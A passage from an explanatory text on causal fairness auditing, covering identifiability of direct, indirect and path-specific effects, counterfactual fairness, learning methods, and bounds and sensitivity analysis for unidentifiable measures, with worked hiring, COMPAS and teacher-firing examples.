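| Applicants under 40 | 6.0 points |
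| Applicants of 40 and over | 10.0 points |

Women under 40 who have a degree illustrate the problem with measures below these rungs. To know how these women would have fared as men, the auditor must know how many of them would still have had a degree. The records show that 30 percent of the younger women and 50 percent of the younger men have one, but not whether the women with degrees would also have had them as men.

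The theorem is a little too sweeping as it stands, because it counts the direct effect among the measures that fail for groups with the same mediators. For women with a given age and degree, the direct effect is

P(y | x1, z, w) − P(y | x0, z, w)

and the auditor can read this off the records. The derivation of the direct effect already passed through this quantity before averaging over degrees. It causes no difficulty because the question leaves the woman's degree as it is, so nobody has to know which degree she would have had as a man. In the example it is 20 points for women with a degree and zero for women without one, which tells the court far more than the average of 7.6. The theorem's restriction does hold for the total and indirect effects in such groups, and for every effect among women whom the firm rejected.

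### Why the columns can stay in their groups

Plečko and Bareinboim also prove that an auditor doesn't need the arrows inside Z or inside W to compute the measures on the identifiable rungs. If grouping the columns of two detailed graphs gives the same standard fairness model, every measure on those rungs has the same formula in both graphs.

The derivations hold for any arrangement of solid arrows among the columns in W that contains no loop. In the COMPAS data, W has three columns, which allow 25 such arrangements, and a value w is a combination of their values, such as no juvenile offences, two prior offences and a felony charge. In each arrangement, the three columns' functions combine into one function that takes X, Z and some background factors and returns the whole combination. The derivations use only the fact that these background factors are independent of those behind X, Z and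 Y. The factors may be correlated with one another, so the derivations would still hold if juvenile and later offences had a hidden common cause, provided it influenced nothing outside W.

This spares the auditor many arguments. A criminologist who thinks that juvenile offences lead to later ones can accept the same direct effect as one who thinks that both reflect how the police patrol a neighbourhood. But they must still agree that the neighbourhood's policing is unrelated to race except through the recorded columns, and few criminologists would. The theorem covers relations within a group of columns and doesn't establish whether a column is in the right group.

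Shpitser and Pearl (2012) prove in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* that merging two nodes of a graph can never make an unidentifiable quantity identifiable, and that in some graphs it makes an identifiable quantity unidentifiable. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a case where Z and Y have a hidden common cause, so none of the fairness measures is identifiable from the grouped graph. When they split Z into two columns and draw all the arrows, the columns account for all of the association between X and Y that X does not cause, and the usual formulas work again. An auditor who can't identify a measure from the grouped graph should therefore try a finer graph before giving up.

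### Counterfactual graphs and the general algorithms

The derivations so far work through the structural functions by hand, but researchers have a mechanical method for other graphs and measures. Alexander Balke and Pearl proposed the first version in 1994. They drew the causal graph twice, once for the actual world and once for the hypothetical one, and let the two copies share their background factors, since both describe the same people. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) extended the method to any number of worlds. Shpitser and Pearl then removed the duplicate nodes and called the result a counterfactual graph.

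Their procedure first draws one copy of the causal graph for each world in the question. It then merges any nodes that must have the same value in two worlds. The method infers independence from the paths in the graph, which is unreliable if two nodes stand for one variable. In the hiring case, the two copies of age become one node because sex doesn't affect age, but the two copies of the degree stay separate. Finally, the procedure deletes every node that has no influence on anything in the question.

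For P(y_x1 | x0), the remaining nodes are X, Z, W_x1 and Y_x1. A dashed arrow joins X to Z, and solid arrows run from Z to W_x1 and Y_x1 and from W_x1 to Y_x1. Every path from X to Y_x1 passes through Z, so the two are independent given Z. This independence allowed us to replace women with men of the same age. For the nested counterfactual, the nodes are X, Z, W_x0 and Y_{x1, w}, and Z is the only connection between Y_{x1, w} and the others. Plečko and Bareinboim prove their theorems from these two graphs because the standard rules for interventions do not cover questions that mix what happened with what would have happened.

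Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2022), in *Identifiability of Causal-based Fairness Notions*, apply the method to a school system that decides which teachers to fire. The suspected source of unfairness is how strong a teacher's class was at the start of the year. The school's neighbourhood affects both the strength of the class and the decision. They ask how often the system would have fired the teachers with strong classes if those teachers had been given weak ones. Their counterfactual graph leads to the same formula as in the hiring case, which averages the firing rates for weak classes across the kinds of neighbourhood, weighting each kind by its share of the strong classes.

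An earlier survey by Makhlouf and colleagues gives figures for a case like this. Of the strong classes, 80 percent are in rich neighbourhoods. The system fires 25 percent of the teachers with weak classes in rich neighbourhoods, but only 1 percent of those with weak classes in poor ones. If the teachers with strong classes had weak ones instead, the system would fire 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 1 = 20.2 percent of them. It actually fires 5.8 percent of them, so the effect of a weak class is 14.4 points. The system also fires 5.8 percent of the teachers with weak classes, so the gap between the two groups is zero. The spurious effect is −14.4 points, which cancels the effect of a weak class.

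A counterfactual question can involve more than two worlds. Shpitser and Pearl consider a patient who took one dose of a drug and also took a second drug. They ask how likely a symptom would have been at another dose of the first drug, given how an intermediate symptom responds to the second. The question involves the actual world and two hypothetical ones, and in their graph the answer is identifiable from experiments.

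Shpitser and Pearl turned the method into an algorithm called ID*. It builds the counterfactual graph and divides it into components, which are sets of nodes connected by shared background factors. The counterfactual's probability is a sum of products, with one factor for each component. ID* then checks whether any component requires one variable to have two values at once, for example because it contains a woman's outcome as a woman and the same woman's outcome as a man. If a component has no such conflict, its probability equals a probability from an experiment that fixes the variables outside it. A companion algorithm, IDC*, handles questions about people with particular characteristics.

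In the firing case, for example, a teacher's actual and hypothetical outcomes share the background factor U_Y, so they belong to one component. The question above doesn't involve the actual outcome, so the algorithm removes it by summing over its values. If the question had concerned only the teachers whom the system fired, the actual outcome would have stayed in, and ID* would have reported failure.

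Shpitser and Pearl prove that ID* and IDC* are complete, meaning that if they fail, no method can determine the quantity from the graph, even with the results of every possible experiment. But success shows only that experimental results would be enough. An auditor who has only observational data needs another algorithm to express each experimental result in terms of that data, and this step can also fail. *Identifying Counterfactual Queries with the R Package cfid* (2022) describes ID* and IDC* as part of a package for the statistical language R.

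Correa and colleagues handle nested counterfactuals and combine the two stages. Their algorithm starts from unnested quantities, adds every variable that influences them, and writes each variable with its direct causes held fixed. It then splits the result into components, checks them for conflicts, and tries to compute each one from the available observational data, experimental data or both. The algorithm is also complete, so if it fails, the quantity is not identifiable from those data.

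One of their examples is the nested counterfactual from the hiring case, in a graph where X and W have a hidden common cause. The algorithm reaches a component that contains both the actual value of X and the mediator under x0. This component is identifiable if the question is about people with X = x0, but not people with X = x1. So if something unrecorded influenced both sex and degrees in the firm's data, the auditor could still compute the women's direct effect with the treatment changed first, because that needs only the degrees they actually have. The auditor could not compute the direct effect with the mediators changed first, because that needs the degrees the women would have had as men. The choice between the rows of the earlier table would then depend partly on which effect can be computed.

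### Permitted and forbidden paths

Courts often accept some mediators and reject others. In their analysis of COMPAS, Plečko and Bareinboim attribute 5.7 points of the racial gap in high-risk predictions to the offence records and 4.0 points to age and sex. They then imagine a judge who rules that the tool may use earlier offences, the degree of the charge and age, but not juvenile offences or sex. The auditor then has to divide the 5.7 points among the three columns of W, and the 4.0 points between age and sex. The grouped graph can't support this division because it has no separate nodes for the columns. The auditor must draw and defend the arrows inside each group, including any dashed ones.

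A path-specific effect runs along some causal paths and leaves out others. Suppose juvenile offences J affect later offences L, and the tool uses both. The judge has forbidden the path X → J → Y but permitted X → J → L → Y. To isolate the forbidden path for white defendants, the auditor needs to know how often the tool would flag them if it saw the juvenile record they would have had as non-white people, together with the later offences that follow from their actual juvenile record. This rate depends on both J_x1 and J_x0 for the same person.

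Avin and colleagues call a variable in J's position a recanting witness. In a graph without hidden common causes, a path-specific effect is identifiable if and only if there is no such variable. Shpitser and Pearl credit the same 2005 paper with the underlying result that if X directly affects J, even a complete set of experiments does not determine the joint distribution of J_x0 and J_x1.

A small example shows how much can depend on it. Suppose 20 percent of white defendants have a juvenile record and 40 percent would have one if they were not white. Suppose also that 80 percent of people with a juvenile record later offend, compared with 20 percent of people without one. The tool flags 60 percent of people who have a juvenile record and later offend, and 10 percent of everyone else. In the overlap model, every white defendant with a juvenile record would also have one if they were not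 white, while in the switch model none of them would.

| | Overlap model | Switch model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Juvenile record either way | 20% | 0% |
| Juvenile record only if non-white | 20% | 40% |
| Juvenile record only if white | 0% | 20% |
| No juvenile record either way | 60% | 40% |
| Actual share flagged among white defendants | 18% | 18% |
| Share flagged if only the forbidden path changes | 20% | 14% |
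| Effect along the forbidden path | +2 points | −4 points |

The two models match on all records and on the result of every experiment. In both, the tool would flag 26 percent of the white defendants if they were not white, so the total effect is 8 points. But the forbidden path adds to the disparity in one model and reduces it in the other.

The switch model is hard to believe. An auditor could exclude it by assuming that being non-white never prevents a juvenile record, for example because the police are never more lenient with non-white teenagers. That would leave only the overlap model, which gives an answer of 2 points. But the arrows in the graph can't express this assumption, because it is about the functions, so the auditor would have to defend it separately.

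The other way out is to move the line between permitted and forbidden so that it no longer divides the paths through J. If the court counted everything that begins with juvenile offences as forbidden, the auditor would need only J_x1. Provided that nothing unrecorded connects the two kinds of offence, the effect for white defendants would be

Σ_{z,j,l} P(y | x0, z, j, l) P(l | x0, z, j) P(j | x1, z) P(z | x0) − P(y | x0)

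In the example this is the full 8 points, because race affects the tool's prediction in no other way. An auditor could give the court that figure, but not the share of it that comes from the tool's use of the juvenile record.

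## The case for fairness to the individual, computed from a structural model

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) define fairness for individuals rather than groups. They consider a decision fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. They distrust average effects because opposite biases can cancel, as with the start-up that favoured younger men and older women. They argue that a firm that denies such cancelling is itself making a claim about what would have happened to individuals, so it should state the assumptions behind that claim.

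Equal rates can also be unfair to individuals within a group. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university whose female applicants have faced barriers to differing degrees. The university can equalise admission rates between men and women by admitting only the women who faced fewer barriers, which does not help the others.

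### The criterion and the calculation

Kusner and colleagues state their criterion for a predictor, written Ŷ, which is the output of a program. They keep it separate from Y, the recorded outcome that the program learns to predict and that past bias may have distorted. For a woman (x0) with confounders z and mediators w, individual counterfactual fairness requires

P(Ŷ_x1 = y | x0, z, w) = P(Ŷ_x0 = y | x0, z, w)

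for every output y. The same must hold for men, and for every z and w. Plečko and Bareinboim find the original notation ambiguous between this version and a stricter one, which compares the outputs separately for every value of the background factors. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, confirms the version above. He is one of the authors of the 2017 paper, and he thinks the two versions differ only in cases of no practical interest.

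Someone who has a structural model can check the criterion in three steps: infer the person's background factors from the record, change X, and rerun the functions. Suppose scores on an aptitude test follow the rule

W = 60 + 10x + U

where x is 1 for men and 0 for women, and U stands for everything else that affects the score. U averages zero in both sexes, so women average 60 and men 70. Take a woman who scored 65. Her U must be 65 − 60 = 5. Changing x to 1 and keeping U at 5 gives 60 + 10 + 5 = 75, which is the score she would have had as a man. If the record allowed several values of U, the auditor would repeat the last two steps for each value and weight the results by its probability.

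One hiring program, the cut-off program, hires anyone who scores 70 or more. Another, the relative program, hires anyone who scores at least 4 points above the average for their own sex.

| | Score | Cut-off program | Relative program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The woman as she is | 65 | Rejects | Hires |
| The same woman as a man | 75 | Hires | Hires |

The cut-off program fails the criterion without using sex, whereas the relative program uses sex and meets it. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with a car insurance example in which aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars but are no more aggressive than other drivers, so an insurer who prices on colour alone overcharges members of that race. In a linear model, an insurer who uses both colour and race in effect recovers aggressiveness, so the price is fair.

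The relative program would still look bad in an audit by group measures. It hires a woman with a score of 65 and rejects a man with the same score, so it has a direct effect in favour of women. An indirect effect of the same size in favour of men cancels this, but under the legal translation that Plečko and Bareinboim propose, the direct effect is evidence of disparate treatment. Kusner and colleagues would say that the woman and the man are not counterparts, because her U is 5 and his is −5. The two approaches can therefore lead to opposite verdicts on the same program even when everyone agrees on the structural model.

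### Three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to build a fair predictor, each with stronger assumptions than the one before. At Level 1, the program uses only recorded variables that X does not affect, so its designer only needs to know which variables those are. At Level 2, the designer assumes there is a hidden trait that X does not affect, such as a student's knowledge, and infers it from the recorded variables. At Level 3, the designer assumes that every recorded variable equals a function of its causes plus an error term, as in the aptitude test, and the program uses the error terms.

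"Counterfactual Fairness" tests its approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task is to predict first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and the score on the law school entrance test. The paper assumes that race and sex affect both the earlier grades and the test score. Level 1 allows only observed variables that race and sex do not affect, so it leaves none to predict from.

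| Predictor | Prediction error (root mean square) |
| --- | --- |
| Uses every column | 0.873 |
| Leaves out race and sex | 0.894 |
| Level 3, error terms | 0.918 |
| Level 2, inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The Level 3 predictor's error is only about 5 percent higher than that of the predictor that uses every column. But the survey doesn't contain the grades any student would have had as a member of another race. To test the two ordinary predictors for unfairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the Level 2 model was true and used it to simulate the missing data.

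### A test that might be reversed

The structural model cannot be inferred from the records. Suppose half the women and half the men who apply to a firm pass its test, and the firm hires everyone who passes. Each applicant has one background factor for the test, U_W, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Two possible worlds fit these records. In the steady world, an applicant of either sex passes if U_W < 0.5. In the reversal world, a woman passes if U_W < 0.5, but a man passes if U_W ≥ 0.5.

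| | Steady world | Reversal world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women who pass and get the job | 50% | 50% |
| Men who pass and get the job | 50% | 50% |
| A rejected woman's chance of the job, had she been a man | 0 | 1 |
| A successful woman's chance of the job, had she been a man | 1 | 0 |

Every rejected woman has U_W ≥ 0.5. If she were a man, she would still be rejected in the steady world but would get the job in the reversal world. Both worlds fit the same standard fairness model and generate the same records, so the probability that she would get the job as a man is not identifiable from those records.

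Even an experiment that assigned sex at random would not distinguish the two worlds, because half of each group would pass in both. The direct, indirect and spurious effects are also zero in both worlds, so an audit based on group measures would find no unfairness in the test. In the reversal world, that audit would miss the harm that Kusner and colleagues warn about, because every applicant's result depends on their sex. Their criterion can't detect this harm from the same records either.

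A complete reversal is easier to imagine in an interview than in an arithmetic test, where it sounds far-fetched. Suppose the interviewers like assertive men and modest women. An assertive woman would then have done better as a man, and a modest woman would have done worse. If the firm doesn't record assertiveness, its files could look the same as those of a firm with impartial interviewers.

Plečko and Bareinboim show that total effects for one person, or for people with the same mediators, are not identifiable from the graph and the records, and the test is one case of this. The limit applies only where there are mediators. Without them, the average effect among women with the same Z is the difference in average outcome between men and women with that Z, which the auditor can calculate from the records.

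In the earlier worked example, the effect of being a man on women under 40 with degrees depends on whether they would also have had degrees as men. If all of them would have, 70 percent would be hired as men, compared with 50 percent now, a gain of 20 points. If having a degree as a woman is instead unrelated to having one as a man, only half of them would have had degrees as men, like the actual men of that age. Their hiring rate would then be 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20 = 45 percent, 5 points lower than now. The average effect for all women under 40 is 16 points in both cases.

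### A dispute about salaries

In an example from Plečko and Bareinboim, performance at work is W = −X + U_W and salary is Y = X + W + U_Y, where X is 1 for men and the background factors U_W and U_Y follow bell curves centred on zero. Men perform one unit worse on average, but a biased executive pays them one unit more for the same performance. These two effects cancel exactly for each employee, so each would have earned the same salary had their sex been different.

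In the alternative model, a man's performance is −1 − U_W, so a higher U_W lowers it. U_W follows a bell curve centred on zero, which is symmetric, so both models produce the same data. A woman with U_W = 1 has a performance of 1. In the original model, her performance as a man would be 0, and the executive's bonus would bring her salary back to where it was. In the alternative model, her performance as a man would be −2, and her salary would be two units lower even with the bonus.

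They also object that the original model satisfies the criterion for every employee, even though the executive plainly favours men. The criterion depends only on the total effect on each person, so it misses direct and indirect effects that cancel within that person. The group measures give the two effects separately, as +1 and −1.

Silva replies that the example contains no predictor. He and his co-authors meant the criterion for choosing which information a new program may use, and had little interest in using it to judge existing outcomes. He adds that path-specific versions exist for anyone who wants to treat performance as a legitimate influence. This defends the 2017 paper fairly well, but it concedes a significant limit on the criterion's use in audits. The criterion covers a hiring program, which is a predictor, but salaries that an executive has already set fall outside its original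 purpose.

### Certifying that the effect is zero

An auditor may not need to measure an effect if they can show in another way that it is zero. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that X does not affect. Changing X does not change the functions or inputs that determine those variables, so each person keeps the same values and the program returns the same output. The proof holds for functions of any shape. If the firm in the test example ignored the test and hired by age or by lottery, it would meet the criterion in both the steady world and the reversal world.

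This is consistent with the impossibility result, which concerns decisions that X can affect through mediators. An auditor who can see a program's inputs, and is confident that X affects none of them, can still certify the program without a structural model. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) lists the same construction among the standard ways to obtain a fair predictor, and extends the criterion to programs that output a set of possible answers instead of one.

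The certificate has its own weaknesses. The law school data had no column suitable for it, and Silva accepts that a program that decides by coin toss would pass. Redlining can also pass, because a lender who decides on postcode alone is counterfactually fair to every applicant if race does not affect the postcode. Plečko and Bareinboim count this failure to detect spurious effects among the criterion's main faults.

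Kusner and colleagues had suggested that in such cases the list of protected attributes may be too short. If it includes race, for example, it should normally include the mother's race as well. Silva later clarified that the definition does not require this, and that the choice is a value judgement for whoever applies it. A bank that wanted to be certified as fair could therefore keep the list short, and the auditor would still have to compute the spurious effect separately.

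Programs built on inferred background factors are fair by construction only if the model behind them is right. Suppose that U has the opposite effect on men's aptitude test scores, so that men score 70 − U. The woman who is 5 points above the women's average would then be 5 points below the men's average if she were a man, and the relative program would reject her. The program would therefore fail the criterion, even though its designer followed the Level 3 recipe correctly.

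### Assumptions that restore a single answer

For a yes-or-no mediator, the usual assumption is monotonicity, which means that changing X can push people in only one direction. Suppose that being a man never turns a pass into a fail. That rules out the reversal world. Because men and women pass at the same rate, any woman who would gain a pass as a man would have to be offset by one who would lose hers. Nobody loses a pass, so sex changes nobody's result, and a rejected woman's chance of getting the job as a man is 0.

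The same assumption also determines the effects for the younger women and their degrees. Every woman with a degree would keep it as a man, so her chance of the job would rise by 20 points. Of every 100 women, 70 have no degree, and 20 of those would have to gain one for the share with degrees to rise from 30 to 50 percent. The hiring rate for those 70 would then be (20 × 70 + 50 × 20) / 70, or about 34 percent, compared with 20 percent now. But monotonicity is a claim about every applicant, and in the interview example it would be false.

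Assuming additive noise serves the same purpose for numerical variables. The assumption fails for pass-or-fail results, because an error term cannot have the same distribution in two groups with different pass rates (unless everyone in one group passes and everyone in the other fails). For the aptitude test, data can refute the assumption. If men's scores were more spread out than women's, the scores could not equal a group average plus an error term with the same distribution in both sexes. But data cannot confirm it, because if U is distributed symmetrically around zero, the rule 70 − U for men produces the same distribution of scores as 70 + U.

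Silva shows that a family of models lies between these two. In these models, each person has two scores, one as a woman and one as a man, and ρ is the correlation between them. Additive noise corresponds to ρ = 1 and the reversed rule to ρ = −1. If the scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a woman who is 5 points above the women's average would score 70 + 5ρ on average as a man, which is 75, 70 or 65 points when ρ is 1, 0 or −1. Every value of ρ fits the same records and experimental results. Kusner and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data on every variable, and advised treating them as provisional conjectures.

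A weaker assumption is that the function behind the mediator is one-to-one, meaning that for people with the same X and Z, a higher background factor always gives a higher mediator value, or always a lower one. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023) prove in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* that this leaves two possible answers. Either the person keeps the same rank in the other group, or the rank is reversed, as in the reversal world, so that a woman in the top tenth of women would be in the bottom tenth of men. Only the further assumption that the function runs in the same direction for both sexes rules out the reversal.

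*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) avoids the question by redefining the counterfactual. Its method recovers a hidden trait V from a person's record, changes the protected attribute, and then draws a new record at random from people with that V in the other group. The paper defends this on the ground that noise represents outside disturbances, such as a neighbour who disrupts a pupil's homework, which need not recur in the counterfactual. Under its assumptions, the criterion reduces to equal rates among people with the same V. This is convenient, but the result now depends heavily on what counts as V and what counts as noise. If assertiveness were treated as noise, the method would classify the biased interviewers' decisions as fair.

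### When a group metric is enough

In some settings, an auditor can test individual fairness with an ordinary group metric. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) identifies three such settings, distinguished by how the bias entered the data.

| Source of bias | Example | Matching group metric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement error | Race affects whether police report and prosecute a crime, but not whether a person commits it | Demographic parity: both groups get positive predictions at the same rate |
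| Selection on the outcome | The data cover only patients who had lab work, which depends on illness and on social class | Equalized odds: the rates are equal among people with the same actual outcome |
| Selection on the predictors | The data cover only people who use a certain bank, which depends on their finances and on a protected attribute | Calibration: among people with the same prediction, the outcome is equally common in both groups |

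The equivalence rests on several assumptions. The protected attribute must have no hidden common cause with the other variables. Its association with the outcome must be "purely spurious", meaning that once the attribute is known, only the part of the inputs that the attribute does not affect carries information about the outcome. The third assumption, faithfulness, is that no two influences cancel exactly. The argument for demographic parity needs this assumption to infer that if a program's predictions are unrelated to race, then race has no path to them, so the program must be using only information that race does not affect.

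The reversal world violates faithfulness, because sex decides everybody's result there and yet the pass rates are equal. Such a violation is much harder to dismiss as a coincidence when a designer has adjusted a program until the rates match, since the adjustment is meant to make influences cancel. The relative program, for example, subtracts the average for each sex, so it hires men and women at equal rates, but it is individually fair only if ρ = 1. Silva uses this kind of predictor to rebut a 2023 paper's claim that demographic parity and counterfactual fairness are basically the same. Anthis and Veitch suggest using existing tools for group fairness to enforce the individual criterion, a use for which their faithfulness assumption is least safe.

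They also ran a small experiment on the Adult data with an artificial protected attribute, introducing each kind of bias themselves. For a counterfactually fair predictor, the matching metric was within 0.004 of zero every time, while the other two were off by 0.08 to 0.82. This illustrates the theorem in data where its assumptions hold by design, but it can't show whether they hold for real attributes such as race or sex.

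### What learning methods assume and how researchers score them

Several research groups now train neural networks to generate the counterfactual values. Ma and colleagues do this within the standard fairness model. One network generates the mediators a person would have had under the other value of X, and a second is trained to distinguish generated mediators from recorded ones. Because two answers are theoretically possible, they train ten generators and penalise the predictor using the one that makes it look most unfair. This is a sensible response to the ambiguity, but the ten generators are not guaranteed to find both answers, and the proof covers only a single numerical mediator.

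To test their method, they simulated law school applicants from functions they had chosen, so they knew the true counterfactuals. They do not benchmark on real data because nobody can observe the true counterfactuals there. For COMPAS, they instead report that their predictor wrongly labels as high risk 35 percent of Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 42 percent for the official score. The improvement is useful, but this error rate is a group metric and would be the same whichever structural model were true.

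In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) make fair predictions without asking the user for a causal graph. They trained a network on about 1.5 million simulated structural models, each with a two-valued protected attribute. For every simulated dataset they also computed fair outcomes by deleting the arrows that leave the protected attribute, and the network learned to predict these outcomes from the biased data. Given a new table, the network predicts fair outcomes directly, in effect averaging over the simulated models that could explain the table. When several models explain it equally well, the prediction depends on how often each appeared in training.

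On 40 percent of 600 simulated datasets, no competing method beat FairPFN on both accuracy and fairness, although some competitors had access to the true causal quantities. On the law school and Adult data, the average effect of the protected attribute on FairPFN's predictions was below 0.01. But Robertson and colleagues calculated that effect from causal graphs they had assumed for the two datasets, so the test relies on assumptions that FairPFN doesn't require from the user. They also report that FairPFN behaves like an ordinary classifier when the protected attribute shares causes with other variables. The standard fairness model allows for such causes between X and Z, and Plečko and Bareinboim find that race is associated with age and sex in COMPAS, and sex with age and race in Adult.

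Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, studied TabPFN, the general-purpose model whose design FairPFN follows. TabPFN's developers also trained it on data from simulated structural models, but without fairness as a goal. Liu and colleagues conclude that this training helps but is not enough to make the predictions fair.

Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, are more explicit about what the data cannot determine. Their method predicts individual counterfactuals and is not specific to fairness. They prove that if every variable is recorded and has independent additive noise, a known causal graph and the observational distribution together determine each person's counterfactual outcome. When the graph is unknown, several graphs may fit the data but imply different outcomes, so their network returns a probability distribution over those outcomes.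 It had the lowest error of the methods compared on six of seven simulated benchmarks with additive noise.

The distribution covers only part of the uncertainty an auditor faces. Han and colleagues train the network only on additive-noise models, which gives zero probability to the alternative salary model, where U_W counts in the opposite direction for men. The network could assign full probability to an employee having earned the same if she were a man, even though the records fit a difference of two units just as well.

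The newest scoring methods need no structural model. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes two ways to make a counterfactual record. One flips only the protected attribute. The other uses a language model to estimate which columns the attribute affected and change them. The unfairness score is the distance between the program's predicted probabilities for the real and altered records, and a score of zero counts as perfect counterfactual fairness.

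Flipping one column tests only for a direct effect. The cut-off program would get a perfect fairness score because it ignores sex, even though it rejects a woman it would have hired had she been a man. The language model might reveal the problem by raising her test score from 65 to 75. But the firm's records are equally consistent with 65, so the 75 would have to come from some other source.

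## The case for reporting a range instead of a number

When the records allow several answers to a counterfactual question, an auditor can decline to answer it, add assumptions until one answer is left, or report every value that the graph and the records allow. Statisticians call the third option partial identification, and they call the lowest and highest values bounds. The economist Charles Manski developed the approach from about 1990. With a range, the auditor has fewer assumptions to defend, and a court can see from its width how much the evidence leaves uncertain.

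Two models can prove that a measure is unidentifiable while giving nearly the same value for it, so a range has to cover every model that fits the data. Makhlouf and colleagues give a version of their teacher-firing example in which the auditor can't see the school's neighbourhood. Two models produce practically the same records, but if every teacher had a weak class, the system would fire 13.5 percent of them in one model and 12.5 percent in the other. If nothing is known about the hidden cause, the full range is much wider, from 7.9 to 57.9 percent. The lower end counts only the teachers who had weak classes and lost their jobs, who make up 7.9 percent of the total. The upper end adds the half of teachers who had strong classes, since the system might have fired none or all of them if their classes had been weak.

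### A range worked out by hand

Suppose 30 percent of the women (x0) and 50 percent of the men (x1) who apply to a firm pass its test. Based only on the test result, the firm makes an offer to 80 percent of those who pass and 20 percent of those who fail. There are no confounders and no hidden common causes. A woman who failed asks how much higher her chance of an offer would have been if she had been a man.

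If there are no hidden causes, 50 percent of the women would have passed had they been men, but the records don't show which ones. Each woman belongs to one of four types, and a single unknown share, a, determines how common each type is.

| As a woman | As a man | Share of women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes | Passes | a |
| Fails | Passes | 50% − a |
| Passes | Fails | 30% − a |
| Fails | Fails | 20% + a |

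No share can be negative, so a lies between 0 and 30 percent. The women who failed are 70 percent of the total, and the chance that one of them would have passed as a man is (50 − a)/70. This is 0.286 if a is 30 percent and 0.714 if a is 0. Passing raises the chance of an offer by 60 points, so being a man would have raised the chance for a woman who failed by between 17 and 43 points. Each value in this range comes from some model that fits the records.

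If we assume monotonicity, meaning that nobody would do worse as a man, then a is 30 percent and the effect is exactly 17 points. This is the most favourable answer for the firm, and a complainant might well dispute the assumption.

For women who passed, the effect lies between −60 and 0 points. The two ranges are linked, because the value of a that produces the largest gain for women who failed also produces the largest loss for women who passed. The average effect for all women is 12 points for every value of a.

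The range widens if we also take into account that the firm rejected the woman. Of every 100 women who fail, the firm rejects 80. If all 100 had passed, it would have rejected only 20. At least 60 of the 80 rejected women would therefore have received an offer if they had passed, and possibly all 80. Her chance of an offer as a man is then at least 0.286 × 0.75, or 21 percent, and at most 71 percent.

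### From best and worst cases to the tightest range

*Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2019) derives bounds for individual counterfactual fairness from a causal graph without hidden common causes. The values a person's mediators would take under the other value of X are unknown, so the upper bound uses the values that lead to the most favourable decision, and the lower bound uses those that lead to the least favourable.

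In the hand-worked example, this means assuming that every woman who failed would have passed as a man, or that none would. The resulting range of 0 to 60 points contains the exact range of 17 to 43 but is more than twice as wide, because the formula doesn't use the men's pass rate of 50%.

In a test on data simulated from a known model, the true effect fell inside the range for each of four groups. The midpoint of a range is not a best guess, though, because the true effect can be close to either end. In one group the range was 17.7 to 47.1 points and the true effect was 46.7. In another the true effect was 14.5 points, exactly the lower bound.

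Later in 2019, the same three researchers and Hanghang Tong found a way to compute the tightest possible range. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses a technique that Balke and Pearl introduced in the 1990s. A hidden factor may take any number of values, but all that matters is how it makes a variable respond to its recorded causes. A yes-or-no variable with one yes-or-no cause can respond in only four ways, which are the four types in the table above.

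The unknowns are then the shares of the response types. Both the recorded frequencies and the fairness measure are sums of these shares, so a computer can search for the shares that make the measure as small or as large as possible while matching the records. This is a linear programme, which standard methods can solve quickly. The bounds are the tightest possible because every model that fits the graph and the records corresponds to some set of shares. But the number of types grows rapidly, and a yes-or-no decision with three yes-or-no causes already has 256. Wu and colleagues keep the problem manageable by using types only for the variables that make the measure unidentifiable.

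In a simulation where the true path-specific effect was 17.9 points, an earlier method gave a range of −26 to 27 points, and the new one gave 17.7 to 18.4. Wu and colleagues also state a rule for judging fairness from a range. With a tolerance of 10 points, a decision is fair if the whole range lies between −10 and 10, and unfair if it lies entirely above 10 or entirely below −10. Otherwise, the data are insufficient to determine whether the decision is fair.

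They applied this rule to the effect of sex in the Adult data, for eight groups defined by age, education and marital status. With the bounds of Wu, Zhang and Wu, the rule classifies the effect as unfair for three groups and fair for one, and leaves four undecided. With the tighter bounds, it classifies one of those four as unfair and leaves three undecided.

A range can also guide the design of a program. Wu, Zhang and Wu randomly change some of an existing program's decisions, just often enough to bring the whole range within 5 points of zero. If their graph is right, the new program is fair to within 5 points in every model that fits the records. On the Adult data, it was 69 percent accurate, compared with 67 percent for a program that used only columns unaffected by sex and 77 percent for one with no fairness requirement.

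All these results assume that there are no hidden common causes. In another simulation, Wu and colleagues allowed a hidden common cause of unlimited strength, and every range became exactly 100 points wide. In one group, 45 percent of people already had the favourable outcome, and the range ran from −45 to 55 points. Those limits are the largest possible fall and rise from 45 percent, so the range reflected only the current rate and nothing else in the records. The true effects in the four groups were between −9 and 15 points, but the method could not establish the sign of any of them.

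### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Sensitivity analysis is a compromise between ruling out hidden causes and allowing them any strength. The auditor assumes that a hidden cause has at most a certain strength, computes the range of values the fairness measure could take, and repeats this for other strengths. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. Analysts usually ask how strong a hidden cause would need to be to explain a finding away. People who know the subject can then judge whether a cause that strong is plausible.

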